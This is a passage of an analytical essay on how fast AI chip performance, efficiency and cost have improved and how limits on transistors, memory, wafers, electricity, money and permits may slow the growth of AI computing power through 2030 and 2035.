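Complex instructions save energy by spreading a fixed energy overhead over more arithmetic. In the same 45 nm process, fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its inputs takes about 30 pJ. A single 16-bit multiplication and addition uses 1.5 pJ, so 95% of the energy is overhead. In 2017 Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores, matrix units that multiply whole blocks of numbers with one instruction. Such an instruction uses 110 pJ for arithmetic and the same 30 pJ for overhead, which raises arithmetic's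 share of the energy from 5% to 79%. This increase of about 16-fold is in line with Dally's factor of 12.5.

The 2023 talk reported a 1,000-fold gain in speed over the ten years up to the H100, with process improvements contributing a factor of 2.5. On the same measure, the B200 is five times as fast as the H100. Comparing the two lists shows that 4-bit numbers and the second die each doubled the speed, while the newer process contributed only a factor of 1.2.

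People often call this pace Huang's law, after Nvidia's Jensen Huang. According to Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, IEEE Spectrum coined the name and a Wall Street Journal column popularised it.

### How much did manufacturing contribute?

The 5,000-fold figure compares the peak speeds of two different kinds of arithmetic. With 16-bit numbers and no sparsity, the B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations per second. That is 570 times the K20X's speed, or growth of 70% a year. This comparison still includes one halving of the number format, from 32 to 16 bits, because the K20X had no faster mode for 16-bit numbers.

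Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, outside the matrix units, has improved much more slowly. Nvidia lists 130 trillion operations per second for its 2026 Rubin GPU. That is 33 times the speed of the K20X from 14 years earlier, an average gain of 28% a year. Designers could have made this arithmetic faster, but they used most of the new transistors for other things.

Transistor counts are also the main reason to doubt that manufacturing contributed only 3×. The K20X has 7.1 billion transistors on 561 mm² of silicon, and the B200 has 208 billion on about 1,600 mm², so density rose about tenfold. Clock frequency rose 2.6-fold, from 0.73 to 1.9 GHz. Crediting both gains to manufacturing gives a factor of 27, or 31% a year.

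Dally's factor probably measures energy instead. The factors for formats, instructions and process multiply to 1,200, close to the 1,250-fold gain in energy efficiency that Dally reports for the same 12 years.

Both ways of counting are defensible. Large matrix units take a lot of transistors, and on a 28 nm chip they would have left little room for anything else. But density alone could not have provided the speed. If the B200's transistors switched as often per cycle as the K20X's and used a third as much energy per switch, the chip would draw nearly 6 kW, about 25 times the K20X's 235 W, instead of the 1 kW it actually draws.

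### Which gains can happen again

Number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings, and only two more are possible before a number has a single bit. Each halving usually doubles a chip's peak speed, so shorter formats could add at most another factor of four.

Loss of accuracy will probably stop the trend earlier than that. The only positive values in the usual 4-bit floating-point format are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so a 5 has to become a 4 or a 6, an error of 20%. Dally compared several ways to space the values of an unsigned 4-bit number. Rounding can change a number by up to 33% with even spacing, 13% with floating-point spacing and 9% with logarithmic spacing. The logarithmic version has four steps per doubling, so its worst error, half a step, is 2^(1/8) − 1. With one bit fewer and the same range, it would have two steps per doubling and a worst error of 19%.

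Chips limit the accuracy lost to shorter number formats by giving each small group of numbers its own scale factor. Nvidia's 4-bit format stores an 8-bit factor for every 16 numbers, so each number takes up 4.5 bits on average. Scale factors take up a larger share of storage as the numbers get shorter.

Rubin can store a model's parameters in about 3 bits each. Each 3-bit code selects one of eight values from a table, and the chip then multiplies 8-bit numbers, so the format reduces memory traffic but not the computation required. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, calculate that a model with 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.09 terabytes in this form, including the tables, compared with 1.49 terabytes in a common 4-bit format.

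There is even less left to gain from complex instructions. The 8-bit matrix instruction in Dally's list uses 160 pJ for arithmetic and 30 pJ for overhead, so removing all the overhead would improve efficiency by a factor of only 1.2.

Sparsity has barely delivered its first doubling in performance. To use it, developers had to set two of every four parameters to zero and retrain the model. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that few did, because the rigid pattern made models less accurate. AMD dropped the feature for its shortest number formats to save chip area. Without sparsity, Dally's 5,000-fold gain falls to about 2,500-fold.

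Rubin uses a different method that detects and skips zeros already present in the data. Nvidia advertises 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second with this method and 35,000 trillion without it. The actual gain depends on how many zeros the data contains, and Chu and colleagues say many engineers doubt that the method will work well.

Adding more dies to a package can keep making the package faster but does little for efficiency. Newer manufacturing processes can keep improving efficiency at about the old rate, since the move from N2 to A14 should improve it by 10 to 13% a year.

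Dally nevertheless expects another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. An Nvidia test chip gives some support for this. It performed 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule with half of its inputs at zero, about ten times the B200's figure for dense data. But it reached that efficiency at 0.46 V, and if it was running at its lowest clock frequency of 152 MHz, as seems likely, it did only about a third as much work per square millimetre as the B200. The test chip also covered 0.153 mm² and had no high-bandwidth memory.

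### The trend at a fixed precision

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares 102 of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025 and analyses each number format separately to get a cleaner measure of progress. It fits an exponential curve to each quantity, once for all the chips and once for only the fastest chip of each year. The speeds in the table exclude sparsity.

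| Quantity | Growth per year, all chips | Doubling time, all chips | Growth per year, fastest chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.43 years | 69% |
| 32-bit speed | 51% | 1.67 years | 58% |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.3 years | 30% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years | 30% |
| Launch price | 15% | 5 years | 23% |
| TDP | 4.6% | 15 years | 8.6% |

A doubling time of 1.43 years is still faster than Moore's law, but part of that growth came from one-time changes. Chips made before 2016 had no 16-bit hardware, so the trend uses their 32-bit speed instead. Together, 16-bit hardware and the first matrix units raised speed about tenfold. Spread over 18 years, that gain equals about 14% a year, so the underlying trend may be closer to 43% a year.

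Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise Huang's law for using only five chips and for comparing speeds in different formats. Nvidia's 2024 version compares the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with the B200, at 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity. That is a thousandfold gain in eight years, or 138% a year. Between the same two chips, dense 16-bit speed rose about 118-fold, or 82% a year. Shorter numbers and sparsity account for the remaining factor of eight or nine. Del Sozzo and colleagues also doubt that their own lower growth rates will last, because several of the improvements behind them were short-term.

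Power grew slowly partly because of which products Nvidia sold. An ordinary expansion card can draw about 300 W, and 60 of the 102 GPUs have a TDP between 200 and 300 W. The TDP of the largest accelerators has recently grown faster, from 700 W for the H100 to between 1,800 and 2,300 W for Rubin in four years, or 27 to 35% a year.

Memory bandwidth has grown much more slowly than peak speed. The number of 16-bit operations a chip can perform for each byte it reads from memory has risen by about 32% a year. Gains in peak speed therefore overstate progress for work that needs a lot of memory traffic, such as generating text for a few users at a time.

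High-bandwidth memory narrowed the gap when Nvidia adopted it in 2016. Its bandwidth has grown by 27% a year, about twice as fast as that of the graphics memory used before. Shorter number formats also help, because the same bandwidth delivers twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit ones, but these gains end once the formats can't be shortened further.

### What a dollar and a watt buy

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips rose by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after adjusting for inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). The estimate covers 24 kinds of chip, each weighted by how much buyers spent on it.

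Performance per dollar rose in spurts, because buyers switch from one generation to the next over a few quarters. It grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, came to account for most spending. A trend fitted to these three years covers only one large change of generation, so it could look different after the next one.

Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in its number format, so halving the bits and doubling the speed counts as no improvement. This removes most, but not all, of the distortion in Huang's law. The GB300 scores 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar, and the GB200 scores 1.8 times. Much of the difference between the two probably comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia made 50% faster on the GB300. A developer who trains with 8-bit numbers would get less of the gain.

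Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 on the same scale, but Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin. Most of the money went to Nvidia, so a fall in that margin could sharply raise performance per dollar even if the technology didn't improve.

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years for energy efficiency. Epoch AI's 2026 overview still uses a rate of roughly 40% a year. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (2024) reports that speed alone has grown 36% a year at 16-bit precision.

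| Annual growth according to | Speed | Speed per watt | Speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dally: shortest format, with sparsity | 104% | 81% | not given |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues: 16-bit, dense | 62% | 55% (fastest chips) | 41% |
| Rahman and Epoch AI | 36% | 40% | 49% |

The 62% and 36% figures differ mostly because they cover different chips and treat matrix arithmetic differently. Rahman's figure covers more than 170 accelerators from many companies, including some that few developers use, while Del Sozzo and colleagues study only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Epoch AI treats ordinary and matrix arithmetic as separate trends. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine them because both compete for the same silicon, so the introduction of matrix units shows up as faster growth in their figures.

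Measured growth is much slower when matrix units are excluded. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a study by Baily and others that excluded them and found that speed grew by 23% a year, close to the 28% for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic between the K20X and Rubin.

The figures per dollar differ for other reasons. Del Sozzo and colleagues use launch prices over 18 years, without adjusting for inflation, and leave out about a third of the chips because they had no price for them. Epoch AI's figure covers three years of estimated purchases.

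Epoch AI's rates are more useful for estimating what a typical buyer gets. The higher rates from Del Sozzo and colleagues better fit the record of the best Nvidia chip at a given time. Dally's rate describes only what a chip can do in its shortest number format, and it can't continue once the formats stop shrinking.

### The last two generations at equal precision

The table compares the dense peak speeds of Nvidia's H100, B200 and Rubin, which are about two years apart. The H100 and B200 figures agree with those in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, which warns that advertised speeds often include sparsity. The figures for Rubin's speeds and bandwidth come from Nvidia, and its power range comes from Chu and colleagues.

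| | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (10¹² operations/s) | 990 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| 8-bit speed (10¹² operations/s) | 1,980 | 4,500 | 17,500 |
| TDP | 700 W | 1,000 W | 1,800–2,300 W |
| Area of the main dies | 814 mm² | about 1,600 mm² | about 1,600 mm² |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| 16-bit operations per joule (10¹²) | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.7–2.2 |
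| 8-bit operations per joule (10¹²) | 2.8 | 4.5 | 7.6–9.7 |
| 16-bit speed per mm² (10¹² operations/s) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 8-bit speed per mm² (10¹² operations/s) | 2.4 | 2.8 | 10.9 |
| 8-bit operations per 8-bit number read | 590 | 560 | 910 |

At 16 bits, efficiency rose by 60% from the H100 to the B200 and then levelled off or fell, mainly because of a design choice. Chu and colleagues explain that Nvidia doubled the width of the matrix units for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers but not for 16-bit ones, because it expected developers to move to the shorter formats. A chip doing only 16-bit work may also draw less than its TDP, so its real efficiency may be higher than the table shows.

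The 8-bit comparison is fairer because the major laboratories now widely use 8-bit formats for both training and inference, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*. Efficiency at 8 bits rose 1.6-fold in the first step and between 1.7- and 2.2-fold in the second. Over the four years, that is 28 to 36% a year, which is slightly below Epoch AI's long-run rate of 40% but does not show a sudden slowdown.

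Speed per unit of area rose only about 16% from the H100 to the B200, because both use versions of the same TSMC process and the B200 got most of its extra speed from a second die. Rubin moved to a 3 nm process and has 60% more transistors than the B200 on about the same area. That made room for 40% more processing blocks, which also run at a 25% higher clock frequency. The comparison slightly overstates Rubin's gain per unit of area, because Nvidia moved some of the input and output circuits onto separate small dies.

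Rubin also draws about twice as much power per square millimetre as the B200. Under Dennard scaling, power per unit area would have stayed the same. Chu and colleagues report that raising the power setting from 1,800 W to 2,300 W increases a rack's power by 20% but its performance by much less, so some operators run their GPUs below the maximum.

Memory bandwidth grew 2.4-fold from the B200 to Rubin, well above its long-run trend, but 8-bit arithmetic speed grew 3.9-fold. In February 2026 Nvidia was aiming for 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth on Rubin, but Chu and colleagues expected early chips to reach only about 20 because memory suppliers were struggling with the required speed. Nvidia now lists 19.2 terabytes per second.

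A site with limited power may not get the full peak speed of its GPUs. Nvidia says a 100 MW site can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which leaves 2.5 kW for each GPU and its supporting equipment. At 225 kW per 72-GPU rack, the racks alone would need 125 MW. The GPUs must therefore run below full power, but Nvidia's total speed for the site is 40,000 times the peak speed of one GPU.

Gains in tests on real models are larger than gains in peak speed. Ibarra and colleagues compared early Rubin tests by the cloud company CoreWeave with their own Blackwell measurements from July 2026. Rubin generated about twice as much text per megawatt as the GB300 at ordinary response speeds, about four times as much at 200 tokens (pieces of words) per second for each user, and 5.4 times as much at 300, a speed the GB300 could barely reach. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports gains of up to 30-fold on recorded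 coding sessions by AI agents. Such ratios also depend on memory, networking and software, and they become very large near the older machine's limit.

The gain per dollar is smaller. Ibarra and colleagues put the full cost of running a Rubin GPU at $3.57 an hour, compared with $1.84 for a GB200. Generating text at up to 100 tokens per second for each user costs about two thirds as much on Rubin as on the GB200. Each dense 16-bit operation at peak speed costs about 20% more on Rubin, because it is only 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 at this work.

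## How the limits affect the growth of AI computing power

Better chips are only one source of growth in AI computing power. Companies also buy more chips every year, and they could keep doing so even if chips stopped improving, as long as they found enough money and electricity. The effect of the physical limits therefore depends on how fast spending and electricity supply can grow.

### What the present growth rate requires

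Two formulas connect these quantities:

growth in computing power = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar

growth in power use = growth in computing power / growth in energy efficiency

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year and energy efficiency about 1.4-fold. These rates imply that spending has grown about 1.7-fold a year (2.5/1.49) and the power that new chips need about 1.8-fold (2.5/1.4).

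These results are approximate because the three rates measure different things. The performance-per-dollar rate covers purchases from 2023 to 2025 and includes only the price of the chips, not the buildings that house them. The efficiency rate is a trend over a longer period among leading chips, not an average of the chips sold. Epoch AI sees signs that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

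The computing power of leading clusters has grown at the same rate for longer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that it grew 2.5-fold a year, as clusters used 1.6 times as many chips each year and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. According to Epoch AI, the clusters' hardware cost and electricity demand both doubled every year, so performance per dollar and per watt improved by only about 25% a year.

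Epoch AI's more recent data on the largest single data centre suggest faster growth. The power record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3 times a year. The computing record has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3 times a year. Dividing computing growth by power growth gives efficiency growth of 43% a year, close to the 40% used here.

### Three cases to 2030 and 2035

AI data centres had a power capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State. If capacity grows 1.8 times in 2026, it will reach about 54 GW by the end of the year. Amazon's New Carlisle site has a capacity of about 1.1 GW and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said a gigawatt costs as much as $50 billion, The Information reports. At those prices, the 24 GW added in 2026 would cost between $0.8 trillion and $1.2 trillion, so the calculation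 below starts from $1 trillion.

The table shows what it would take to keep computing power growing 2.5-fold a year under different rates of chip improvement after 2026. The middle column removes 10% a year from both performance per dollar and efficiency. This 10% is manufacturing's share in Dally's breakdown of Nvidia's gains, and the low end of what the A14 node should add to efficiency.

| | Trends continue | No transistor gains, design gains go on | No efficiency gains |
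|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar, per year | 1.49× | 1.35× | 1× |
| Energy efficiency, per year | 1.4× | 1.27× | 1× |
| Growth in spending needed, per year | 1.7× | 1.8× | 2.5× |
| Growth in power needed, per year | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.5× |
| Spending in 2030 | $8 trillion | $12 trillion | $39 trillion |
| Power at the end of 2030 | 550 GW | 800 GW | 2,100 GW |
| Spending in 2035 | $105 trillion | $250 trillion | $3,800 trillion |
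| Power at the end of 2035 | 10,000 GW | 23,000 GW | 200,000 GW |

Even if chips keep improving as they do now, 2.5-fold growth would take more electricity in 2030 than the United States uses today (about 500 GW on average, out of about 3,500 GW worldwide). By 2035 it would cost nearly as much as the world economy now produces, which is around $120 trillion a year. Growth has to slow well before then, whatever happens to transistors.

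The left-hand column also becomes physically doubtful, because it requires a 20-fold gain in efficiency between 2026 and 2035. Ho and colleagues calculated that gains of up to 200-fold are possible, but a tenfold gain is easier to defend for a programmable chip.

Companies are more likely to accept slower growth than to spend $39 trillion a year on chips. If spending keeps growing 1.7-fold a year and the power supply keeps up, annual sales of computing power will rise 39-fold between 2026 and 2030 on present trends, 27-fold without transistor gains, and 8-fold without any efficiency gains. Losing the transistor gains would delay the 39-fold rise by about six months, and losing all efficiency gains would delay it by about three years.

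The effect of losing transistor gains depends on how much chip improvement comes from manufacturing. If manufacturing accounts for all the growth in density and clock frequency, it contributes 31% a year instead of 10%, and spending would have to grow 2.2-fold a year to make up for the loss. But for performance per dollar, even 10% may be too high, since a transistor on a new node is hardly any cheaper.

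Chip improvements matter more once spending levels off, because they are then the only source of growth in annual sales of computing power. Over five years of flat spending, those sales would rise 7-fold at today's rate of improvement, 4.6-fold without transistor gains, and not at all if chips stopped improving.

The record for power at a single data centre has grown 2.3-fold a year. This is faster than total power must grow if trends continue, and almost as fast as it must grow with no efficiency gains. But a single site can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the new chips, so its growth doesn't show that total power could grow fast enough.

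This growth also cannot last long. At 2.3 times a year, the power of the largest single site would rise from about 1 GW today to 28 GW in 2030. Under the older trend, with power doubling every year, it would reach 9 GW. Known plans already fall short of the recent growth in computing power. Epoch AI puts the largest data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s and expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. That is a 2.5-fold increase in about 14 months, while the recent rate of doubling every seven months would give a fourfold increase. Companies may still announce larger sites, but they have little time left to build them by January 2028.

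### Dettmers, Fu and the end of hardware progress

In December 2025, Tim Dettmers argued in the essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that the growth of AI computing power was about to end. Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, had helped develop the short number formats that newer GPUs use.

Dettmers's essay starts from the fact that shrinking transistors improves the efficiency of arithmetic much faster than that of moving data. He thinks GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018 and have since gained only from one-time additions, such as matrix units, high-bandwidth memory, and 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. In his view, better racks would bring a few more gains, but those would run out in 2026 or 2027.

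Dettmers also argued that each equal step of progress in AI takes exponentially more computation. While GPUs were improving exponentially too, developers could pay for those steps with a roughly linear rise in spending. Without better GPUs, the cost rises exponentially. Dettmers concluded, "We have maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

Dan Fu, who leads research on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later. He argued that developers use existing chips inefficiently, according to Together AI's summary in *Research POV* (2025). Leading training runs often achieve only about 20% of the chips' peak speed, and inference often achieves less than 10%. The models of the time had also been trained on older hardware, so they did not yet show the effect of clusters with more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs. The two continued the argument in January 2026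 in *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), an episode of The MAD Podcast.

Sales and construction have not matched the shorter of Dettmers's two timetables. The largest data centre grew from the equivalent of about 470,000 H100s in December 2025 to 1.5 million in November 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's TPUs through the chip company Broadcom doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Dettmers's longer timetable, of two years, runs until December 2027.

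The evidence on GPUs themselves is mixed. Performance per dollar was still growing fast in 2025, even after adjusting for lower-precision number formats, which is hard to reconcile with a peak in 2018. Two of the features on Dettmers's list, high-bandwidth memory and matrix units, also date from before 2018. But Rubin's large gains in 8-bit arithmetic came with more expensive 16-bit arithmetic, as Dettmers would expect when designers can only improve one thing by giving up another.

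The essay's argument is weaker where it moves from limits on chips to limits on scaling. If GPUs stopped improving tomorrow, computing power could still grow 1.7-fold a year for as long as spending grew at that rate. Scaling would become much more expensive, but it would not end in a year or two. Dettmers gives no estimate of when the money or the power would run out.

Slower growth in computing power would still delay improvements in AI models, for the reason Dettmers gives. Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* describes a 2020 OpenAI finding that ten times the computation lowers a language model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by about 11%. A tenfold increase takes two and a half years if computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, and almost four and a half years if it grows 1.7-fold.

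Fu is right that chips rarely reach their peak speed, but the size of the gap depends on the number format used to measure the peak. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s, a version of the H100, according to Epoch AI. The model used about 37 billion parameters for each of 14.8 trillion tokens, and training takes about six operations per parameter and token, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ in total. Each GPU therefore averaged 330 trillion operations per second, which is 17% of its peak speed with 8-bit numbers and 33% of its peak with 16-bit numbers, and DeepSeek used both formats.

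Better software could probably double or triple utilisation, but only once. Raising it from 20% to 60% would add as much usable computing power as about 14 months of growth at the present rate.

Low utilisation is a less reliable sign of waste in inference. An H100 can perform about 590 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one 8-bit number from memory. If it generates text for 30 users at once, it does 60 operations with each parameter it reads, so it runs at about 10% of its peak speed even though its memory bandwidth is fully used. Software can raise utilisation by grouping more users together, but each of them may then wait longer. Further gains require faster memory.

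Epoch AI calculates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The first figure also accounts for memory and the links between chips, so newer hardware made each unit of computing power nearly 1.8 times as useful for this work. Peak speed alone is therefore a poor test of whether hardware is still improving. The calculation is based on chip sales, so it provides little evidence for or against Fu's claim that existing chips have room to spare.

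### Chips, packaging and memory

Manufacturing capacity may limit the growth of AI computing power before physical limits do. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of the views of SemiAnalysis's founder Dylan Patel, names logic chips and memory as the main bottlenecks by 2030.

A rough wafer count supports the point about logic. Epoch AI estimates that customers had received chips equivalent to about 15 million H100s by late 2025. It also reports that the world's stock tripled that year, so about 10 million arrived in 2025. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, they will reach 25 million H100 equivalents in 2026 and nearly a billion in 2030.

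A full-size die in a B200 does slightly more 8-bit work than an H100. About 60 such dies fit on a wafer, so if a fifth are unusable, the chips sold in 2026 require about 450,000 wafers. If speed per square millimetre keeps rising by 46% a year, as it did from the H100 to Rubin, the chips sold in 2030 would require about 4 million. TSMC's factories could make about 17 million wafers in 2024, but mostly on much older processes.

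If speed per square millimetre stopped rising, the 2030 figure would be about 18 million wafers. The limits on transistors and the shortage of factories make each other worse, because chips that do less work per unit of area take more factory space to supply the same computing power.

Packaging capacity has to grow as fast as the silicon, by about 1.7 times a year on the same assumptions. TSMC's planned larger packages will not reduce this need, because each holds more dies but fewer fit on a wafer. A 300 mm wafer has enough area for at most 15 packages of 5.5 reticles, but only five of 14 reticles. The same total area of silicon therefore still needs about as much packaging capacity. Packaging lines are easier to add than factories for leading-edge transistors, because packaging features are far coarser.

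Patel also predicts an "enormous incoming memory crunch". The memory on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs has grown by 23% a year and their 16-bit speed by 62%. If those rates continue, increasing computing power 2.5-fold each year requires 2.5 × 1.23/1.62, or 1.9, times as much high-bandwidth memory every year, and 13 times as much in 2030 as in 2026. The memory industry usually increases its output by less than 25% a year, and a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory uses roughly three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Manufacturers can convert lines that now make memory for phones and computers, but buyers of that memory would then pay more, and the lines available to convert will also run out.

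Product delays, such as the one reported for Nvidia's Kyber rack, slow the growth of AI computing power less than shortages do, because a delay doesn't necessarily reduce the number of GPUs sold.

### Electricity

In December 2025 Ho, Edelman and colleagues at Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck in the United States than most people think. The relative costs of electricity and data centres support this view. At $70 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt of continuous power costs about $0.6 billion a year. A gigawatt of data centre at New Carlisle's price costs $6.4 billion a year if its owner writes it off over five years. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the combined cost by only 9%. A company that can get power sooner from its own gas turbines has good reason to pay extra for it, because leaving accelerators idle would cost far more.

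Speed is a strong reason to do this. Builders can complete a gigawatt data centre in about two years, according to Epoch AI, but a grid connection can take much longer. Patel expects the country to add 20 GW a year from gas turbines, restarted nuclear plants and grid upgrades.

Others consider energy the tightest constraint. According to a Stanford course website, usable computing power can grow only as fast as its slowest-growing input, which is energy capacity at 15% a year, compared with 45% for chip production, 35% for networking and 28% for memory bandwidth. This can't be right as it stands, because computing power has been growing 2.5-fold a year. AI's 30 GW was less than 1% of the world's average electricity use, so AI can grow much faster than the total supply by taking a larger share of it. More efficient chips also provide more computing power per gigawatt.

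A better objection is that electricity would become a bottleneck within about a year if supply grew no faster than Patel expects, even if it has not been one so far. About 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States. If the country takes the same share of new power, it will need about 17 GW of the 24 GW added worldwide in 2026, which is within Patel's 20 GW. On the same trend, it would need 30 GW in 2027 and 54 GW in 2028.

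If the United States does add 20 GW every year and the rest of the world adds another 8 GW, total capacity will reach about 165 GW at the end of 2030. That is three times the capacity at the end of 2026 and close to the 156 GW of demand that McKinsey, a consulting firm, projects for 2030. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year and operators replace their old chips, the 165 GW could run about 12 times as much computation as at the end of 2026. Without transistor gains it could run about 8 times as much, and with no efficiency gains only 3 times. Because efficient transistors allow more computation with the same power, they are more valuable when electricity is short.

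### Money and local opposition

Companies already find it harder to pay for growth out of their own income. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks was 1.4% of American GDP early that year, up from 0.7%. If it grew 1.7-fold a year, it would reach about 11% of today's GDP by 2030, more than three times what the United States spends on defence.

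The Information describes capital as the primary bottleneck, and introduces a panel on the subject with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. It puts the cost of reaching McKinsey's 156 GW at nearly $7 trillion. That is plausible, since adding 126 GW to the 30 GW of late 2025 would cost $6.3 trillion at Huang's price. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) accepts that leading laboratories are planning projects that cost far more than their profits, but concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Both views can be right, because the companies on the panel rent out GPUs and must borrow heavily before customers pay them, while a leading laboratory can persuade larger companies to build for it.

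Local opposition could matter sooner than money or transistors. In November 2026, SemiAnalysis judged that construction for 2027 was largely assured but construction for 2028 was less certain, and named a long freeze on permits in Texas as the biggest risk. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in that month's elections, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Builders can move to another state or country, but moving may delay them by a year or more.

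At 2.5-fold annual growth, delaying all new capacity by one year leaves the industry with 40% of the new computing power it would otherwise have received that year. Four years without transistor gains leaves it with 68%. The end of transistor scaling is therefore a smaller threat to growth before 2030 than a shortage of wafers, memory or electricity, or a widespread refusal of permits.

### Spreading one training run over many sites

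Developers could ease the shortage of grid connections by training one model at several sites. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites across thousands of kilometres. Each site would need about 0.8 GW, slightly less than the largest data centres use today.

Each site would keep at least one complete copy of the model, so the sites would exchange only the proposed parameter changes at the end of every step. If 12 sites train a model with a trillion parameters and average the changes by passing them around a ring, each site sends about 3.7 terabytes per step. If each step takes ten seconds and the transfers overlap with computation, each site needs a connection of about 3 terabits per second. One pair of optical fibres can carry several times that.

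Splitting each layer of the model between sites would be far slower. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 km through a fibre. For a model with 100 layers that needs four exchanges per layer, signal travel would take up at least 4 seconds of every step, regardless of bandwidth. The chips that share a layer therefore have to be close together, so dense racks remain useful even in a run that spans a continent.

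Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they spread a training run across many sites, since one site is simpler to operate and a fault at any of the 12 sites can hold up the others. Spreading a run out lets a developer use power wherever it is available, so the largest connection a local grid can offer need not limit the size of the run. It does not increase the total supply of electricity, chips or money.

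### What slower growth would do to AI progress

Training better models also depends on better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that each year developers need only about one-sixth as much training computation as the year before to reach the same level of capability. The computation used in the largest training runs has also grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Together, these trends increase effective computation about 30-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, which suits growth by multiplication, algorithms account for 53% of that increase.

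If algorithms kept improving at that rate, cutting the growth in training computation from 5-fold to 2.5-fold a year would slow progress by a fifth. Cutting it to 1.7-fold would slow progress by a third, and stopping it would slow progress by just under half. Growth will have to slow somewhat anyway, because training runs cannot keep growing twice as fast as the supply of chips.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of threefold a year and finds 16- to 60-fold for models catching up to a level others have reached. If training computation stopped growing, AI progress would slow by about 60% under the lowest estimate and about 30% under the highest. The high estimates probably overstate progress at the frontier, because models that are catching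 up can learn from the output of more advanced ones.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gives algorithms an even larger role in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and writes that they have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that were the most capable of their time. The largest known training run among Epoch AI's estimates, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶. At 20% of its 16-bit peak speed, Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four days.

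Some of Kaplan's data separate pretraining, which teaches a model to predict text, from reinforcement learning, which then rewards it for solving problems. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149, well above GPT-4.5's 137, despite a worse pretraining result. The scores come from tests with different settings, so small gaps may mean little, but the gap between the two OpenAI models is large.

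Chips still matter. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms. A four-day final training run may follow months of experiments. The benefits of some algorithms also appear only in large models, so developers with less computing power might not notice that an idea works. Epoch AI puts the gain from the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, at 10- to 50-fold at large scale, while some smaller innovations gave no saving in training.

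Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model that captures this dependence:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

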